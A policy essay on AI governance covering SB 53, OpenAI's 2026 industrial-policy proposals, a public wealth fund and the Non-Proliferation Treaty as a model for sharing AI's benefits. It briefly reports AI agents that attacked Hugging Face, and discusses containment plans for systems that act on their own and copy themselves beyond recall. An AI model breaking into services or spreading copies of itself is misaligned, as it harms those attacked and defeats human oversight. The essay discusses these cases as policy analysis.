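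The exemptions could cover dangerous models, however. A small company could build one, or a more efficient training method could produce one with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged that it might need further laws for such cases. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Exempting small firms would work badly for hiring systems, because a start-up's biased software can reject as many applicants as a large company's. The EU Act therefore applies most of the same duties to both, but reduces the burden on small firms through simpler documents, lower fees and smaller fines. Start-ups still have to pay for engineers and lawyers, but exempting them fully would leave applicants with less protection from biased software.

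There is little evidence on the size of these costs. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value in total. The Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal, based on an early draft, and companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk rules.

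Independent investigations can cost much more. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in AI credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is 0.08% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold but 8% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. SB 53 does not require such inquiries, but California has since passed a law to certify independent verifiers by January 2028. If verification becomes compulsory, public computing power such as CalCompute could lower the cost for small developers and make verifiers less dependent on the companies they investigate.

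## Proposals that pair containment with shared gains

In April 2026, an OpenAI paper proposed emergency plans for dangerous AI systems alongside a public wealth fund, a "right to AI" and a safety net that expands automatically. The company has since asked for firmer safety rules and reportedly offered the US government up to 5% of its shares, a stake that might pay each American about $5 a year. Countries have made comparable bargains, accepting restraint in return for nuclear technology and sharing virus samples in return for vaccines. Those agreements achieved a lot, but AI lacks several of the conditions that helped them.

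### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out how governments might prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. OpenAI calls its 20 ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, 11 concern the economy and nine safety and oversight.

OpenAI deals with the conflict between limits and access by treating the most powerful models separately. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes a passage in which OpenAI accepts that some systems may need controls, but argues that taking part in the economy should depend on having useful, affordable and private AI, not the most powerful models. That works for a shopkeeper who needs help with the accounts, but does little for a virologist or a hospital's security team, whose work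 requires the abilities that developers restrict.

| Proposal | What OpenAI describes | What its summary leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment playbooks | Coordinated plans for limiting harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems | What triggers them, who leads, who may act without the developer |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses | Whether reporting is compulsory, deadlines, penalties |
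| Audits | Common standards and a network of auditors; checks before and after release for a few highly capable models | Who may block a release |
| Public wealth fund | Every citizen gets a stake in the growth that AI brings | Size, contributions, who manages it |
| Right to AI | Affordable, widespread access and training | The minimum service, who pays for it |
| Taxes | More revenue from capital and AI-driven gains | Rates |
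| Safety nets | Extra support that starts when disruption passes a threshold | The thresholds, who pays |

Axios (2026) reported that the playbooks are for systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. The developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines, so a workable playbook would have to specify what cloud companies and network operators should look for and what they may shut down. OpenAI wants governments to help coordinate the response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* is more concrete about preparation. It proposes that developers announce in advance how they test for dangerous abilities and which results would trigger a stronger response.

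OpenAI's incident-reporting proposal is better than California's current rule, SB 53, because it includes near misses. SB 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under OpenAI's proposal, reports would go to a designated public authority, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges New Economic Rules for the AI Era*.

The tax proposal responds to the possibility that AI will replace many workers, which would shrink the payroll taxes that help fund Social Security. OpenAI suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also mentions taxing automated labour. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* points out that such a tax would be hard to assess because people and AI often do a job together. A tax on profits would not require separating their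 contributions.

The safety net is structured like a containment plan. When measures of job losses from AI reach a preset level, unemployment benefits, cash assistance and wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job) would increase without a new law, then shrink again as conditions improved. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critique by an author who works in AI and supports it, calls the triggers "genuinely interesting" but finds no thresholds, metrics or source of money in the proposal.

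The trigger's metric matters as much as its threshold. If the trigger counts only jobs lost to AI, employers and officials can argue for months over whether AI or weak sales caused the redundancies. A trigger based on total unemployment would be much quicker, but it would also pay out in an ordinary recession. That seems tolerable, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too.

### What a public stake in OpenAI would pay

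OpenAI's paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the wealth fund. OpenAI has since discussed a first contribution, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company proposed donating 1–5% of its equity so that taxpayers would not have to pay. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks in July as early. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half and that no legal mechanism for such a transfer existed.

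The payment to each person depends on four numbers:

Yearly payment = value of the companies × public share × payout rate ÷ number of people

Suppose that OpenAI keeps its June valuation of $850 billion after inflation, that the fund earns 4% a year and pays all of it out, and that 340 million people share the money equally.

| Source of the fund | Size of the fund | Paid out each year | Per person each year |
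| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $340 million | $1 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $425 billion | $17 billion | $50 |
| A yearly levy on many companies, after ten years | $4.5 trillion | $179 billion | $526 |

The last row uses an idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed separately. As Gardels describes it, companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. The row is based on covered companies with a constant total value of $20 trillion. Each new issue of shares slightly dilutes the fund's older holdings, so after ten years it would own 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, of those companies.

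On the same assumptions, the fund would need $8.5 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a year, equivalent to full public ownership of ten companies the size of OpenAI. The 5% stake could still become valuable if OpenAI grew enormously, which is the situation the fund is designed for. But growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone.

Existing public funds have a fixed source of income. According to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, Norway taxes oil at about 78%, and Alaska's constitution dedicates 25% of mineral royalties to its fund. Alaska also has fewer than a million people to share the money. A single donation from one company is much less reliable than either source, because nothing obliges the company to give again or its competitors to give at all.

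*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that a stake could also make the government a worse regulator. If withdrawing a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion. Each citizen would lose only 50 cents a year, so voters would hardly notice. But under the ten-year levy, a similar fall across all the companies would cost each person about $53 a year, which might make a shutdown unpopular. A fund that shares AI's gains more successfully therefore gives more people a reason to oppose limits on AI.

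OpenAI's proposal reduces this problem by having the fund invest in many companies, including both those that build AI and those that use it. The government could reduce it further by giving the shares to independent managers who have no contact with the officials who decide on recalls.

### Self-interest, vagueness and the replies

The fund is also central to the complaint that OpenAI offers other people's money. In April, the company committed to a pilot programme of fellowships and grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its own products. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* puts the company's revenue at $25 billion a year, or $100,000 about every two minutes. The essay also points out that OpenAI used to have a stronger way to share its gains. The company capped investors' returns, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. OpenAI removed the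 cap when it restructured in October 2025.

The nonprofit received 26% of the new company instead. Its share is worth about $221 billion at the June valuation, five times as much as the stake OpenAI has discussed giving to the government. The public may therefore gain more from the nonprofit's spending than from the fund, but the nonprofit decides which causes to support.

Other critics point to OpenAI's record. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, which included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all similar to ideas in its paper. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the paper's suggestions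 on audits and incident reporting. But Calvin also noted that a political group funded largely by OpenAI's president was campaigning against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

Goldman also quotes two policy specialists on the lack of detail. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that senators had heard most of the ideas in 2023 and that the problem was the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that changes this large need years of political work, and that publishing proposals without doing that work provides cover for "regulatory nihilism".

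Critics disagree about which way the paper leans. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* describes it as an attempt to win over Democrats, who might do well in the midterm elections. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, sees schemes like this one as progressive tools for controlling society. Changing the plan cannot answer both objections, since a bigger fund and stronger enforcement would satisfy the first critic and alarm the second.

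OpenAI's defenders mostly concede its self-interest. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN technology office, called the company the most interested party in the debate, but agreed with it that governments had fallen behind. Gardels considers the plan more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. Altman told Axios that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, and that he wanted a serious debate. Salvaggio also allows for a charitable explanation of the lobbying, that OpenAI may have objected less to the aims of SB 1047 than to its details or to a state making the rules.

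A company's motives do not make a wealth fund a bad idea. OpenAI's response when somebody proposes a binding version is better evidence of its commitment, and on safety that evidence has improved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes a later plan for a federal framework, based on the California, New York and Illinois laws, that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would enforce. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require testing, incident reporting and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

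The evaluator in OpenAI's plan still cannot block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), while Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, but that leaves the decision with the company. The plan to share gains is further behind than the safety plan. OpenAI has asked Congress for safety rules by a deadline, but has made only a reported offer of shares for the fund.

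### Access to AI as a right

OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet, and wants it to be affordable for workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and neglected communities. Because OpenAI sells AI, subsidizing access would also subsidize OpenAI. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* contrasts this proposal with the electrification of rural America in the 1930s, when the government got power lines built where private companies had not built them. The equivalent today would be public computing power, such as the cluster California has yet to fund, or open models that libraries can run themselves.

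Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that because developers trained their models largely on knowledge the public produced, selling the models' answers only to those who can pay would privatise something the public made. In their view, patents and copyrights expire because society has an eventual claim to such knowledge, and public libraries put that claim into practice. They add that people who can afford a premium service borrow abilities that others spent years acquiring.

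The first part of this argument supports giving the public some return, but not necessarily access. A tax on developers' profits would also repay people for their contribution, and it would reach those who never use a chatbot. The second part better supports access in particular, because money does not help a pupil whose classmates all have a tutor that their school pays for.

Crowcroft and colleagues limit the right they propose because AI uses energy, and if everybody uses it without restraint, later generations bear the consequences. To show the scale of future demand, they imagine 1.47 billion people whose phone apps each send 60 requests a second at peak, or about 88 billion requests a second in total. That rate is very high. At one request a minute, the total would be about 25 million a second, 1/3,600 as many. The concern about energy may still be justified, but the total mostly reflects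 the rate they chose.

They want the law to protect access within those limits, and outline a network that would run AI closer to its users instead of in a few huge data centres. In practice, a right to a scarce resource means that everyone is guaranteed a minimum before anyone can buy more. The EU AI Act does not provide this guarantee.

A right to AI would also have to coexist with guardrails. Nobody proposes a right to help with pathogens, so the right would cover an ordinary level of service, and restrictions beyond that would need reasons. Users who lost Fable 5 in June had no claim to a substitute or a quick appeal, and even a limited legal right could have given them both. OpenAI's version consists of availability and training, and does not appear to give anyone a claim they could take to court.

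### The nuclear bargain

OpenAI's wealth fund would pay citizens, which in a US plan means Americans. Sharing the same 5% stake among 8 billion people would give each of them about 21 cents a year. The paper does propose an international network of AI institutes, but their job would be to share information about risks, coordinate tests and respond to crises. For a bargain that also shares benefits between countries, the usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Its first four articles contain the exchange:

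- **Article I.** The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- **Article II.** All other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III.** Those members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- **Article IV.** Every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it agree to do so.

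In Article VI, the members also promise to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on an American or Soviet guarantee or never wanted the expense. But it gave governments that chose not to build nuclear weapons some assurance that their neighbours were not building them either.

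The failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are also informative. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and inspectors got stronger powers only after it was discovered in 1991. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals while demanding restraint from everyone else.

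Sharing peaceful technology brought benefits, including radiotherapy and better crops, though much of the agency's assistance depends on voluntary contributions. Sharing the technology also spread some of the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India was outside the treaty, but the test led exporters to tighten their rules for everyone.

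### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

The second precedent began around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories. Companies could use such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. The refusal endangered everyone, because scientists need current samples to track how a virus is changing.

In 2011, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine manufacturers that receive the samples sign a contract and choose what to give in return. One option is to reserve at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO, as a donation or at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's influenza laboratory network also contribute money each year,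 which helps poorer countries prepare.

Countries are sharing samples again, and the contracts cover hundreds of millions of future doses. However, the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, so nobody knows whether the manufacturers would deliver. A government could still forbid a factory on its territory to export vaccines during an emergency. The framework also covers only influenza, so poor countries had no comparable contracts when Covid-19 arrived, and rich countries bought most of the early doses.

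The exchange has also weakened because companies can increasingly design vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence. Anyone can download the sequence, so companies may not need the physical sample that obliges them to sign a contract. In 2025, the organisation's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement but left the details of its system for sharing samples and benefits to a later annex.

### Which benefits countries could share

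Research on similar arrangements for AI is recent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and skills; access to finished systems; and the money AI earns. It also gives three reasons for sharing: doing so could support development in poorer countries, give those countries more control over their own technology, and serve the sharing countries' foreign policy, for instance by winning partners for safety agreements.

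These reasons favour different benefits. A country that wants control over its technology needs chips and trained people, and would gain little from a subscription to an American chatbot. A government that wants to reduce infant deaths might prefer the subscription, or the money. The options also carry very different risks.

| Benefit | Can the supplier stop it later? | How it could spread danger |
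| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Future payments only | Hardly at all |
| Finished products, such as medicines or software patches | Future deliveries only | Very little, though a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, within hours | Users may get round its safeguards |
| Chips | Future deliveries only | The owner can run or train any model on them |
| Model weights | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

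The table runs from the safest benefits at the top to those that make a country most independent at the bottom. A bargain meant to limit dangerous AI will therefore tend to offer poorer members the benefits they want least. The same problem arose under the nuclear treaty with uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes an explicit bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them. The countries that have the technology would accept limits first, which addresses the most common complaint about the nuclear treaty. The plan would still need a way to deal with Chinese open models, which countries can download without joining the agreement.

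Chatham House recommends preparing treaties before they are politically possible, because governments in a crisis have little time and tend to use mechanisms that already exist. This is also good advice for agreements on sharing AI's benefits. If negotiators prepare only emergency controls, governments will probably adopt nothing else in a crisis, and countries without AI will have lost their best chance to ask for something in return.

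### What New Delhi and Manchester commit anyone to

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave more attention to access and development than earlier summits in the series, which began with a focus on safety. Its declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is intended to widen access to basic AI resources. The charter sets out a shared aim, but it is voluntary and non-binding. It does not require any government to provide chips, money or models, or any company to limit a system, and it does not exchange one commitment for another.

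In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far the compact is a British proposal and binds nobody.

The list does include beneficial use, and the G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so its members include both countries that build frontier models and countries that mostly buy them. But promising to use AI beneficially does not commit a country to sharing it. Negotiators could make the compact a real exchange by specifying how much countries would receive, such as a fixed amount of computing time for those that report incidents.

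### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Model weights are harder to control than uranium, which is heavy and difficult to enrich, and which inspectors can weigh. Weights are stored in files, so a thief can copy them without removing the original and send the copy across a border in minutes. Advanced chips are more like uranium, because few factories can make them and inspectors could count them. Chip controls would be most effective at limiting the training of new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips, and much less effective at limiting models that people have already downloaded.

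Hosted access is like reactor fuel in that the customer depends on a regular supply, which the supplier can stop. This makes hosted access easier to share safely than weights or chips, but also a poor reward, as Fable 5's foreign users discovered in June. A country that gave up its own AI programme for access to an American model would want a guarantee that the US government could not cut it off over an unrelated dispute. One solution would be a contract that allowed suspension only for stated dangers and guaranteed access to an older model during any suspension.

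Private companies hold most of the technology, but international agreements can still cover them. The nuclear treaty binds governments, which then license the companies that export reactors. The influenza framework uses contracts, which companies sign to get the samples. Poorer countries have nothing quite like those samples to withhold from AI developers. They can offer customers, electricity and recordings of languages that are scarce online, but a developer can do without any one country's contribution. Much of the public knowledge that Crowcroft and colleagues want repaid is already in the training data, so its owners can no longer bargain by withholding it.

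The companies also disagree about whether restraint makes anyone safer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) collects their positions from two weeks in July. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued that open models strengthen defenders, and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg argued that making superintelligence widely available would protect against control by a few companies and governments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it starts to advance beyond human control. Huang and Zuckerberg treat sharing itself as the safety measure, so they would see no reason to make it conditional on restraint.

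Some benefits reduce risk as they spread. Patching the software in a country's health system or stockpiling vaccines there also protects its neighbours, whoever pays. Sharing a powerful hacking model, even with a friendly government, could increase risk if an intruder took over an approved account. A bargain could therefore begin with software patches, medicines and money, and add access to stronger models as a country shows that it can secure them.

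The hardest problem is that most countries can offer little restraint in return for shared benefits, because few can train a frontier model. Dozens of states could eventually have built a nuclear weapon, so their promises not to were valuable. With AI, the most important promises would have to come from the United States and China, which need shared benefits least. The countries with the strongest claim to those benefits could offer smaller commitments, such as policing chip smuggling, reporting incidents and refusing to host training runs that other countries have banned. These commitments will become more valuable as data centres spread, so poorer governments may get better terms by negotiating together than by each accepting the first discount a company offers.
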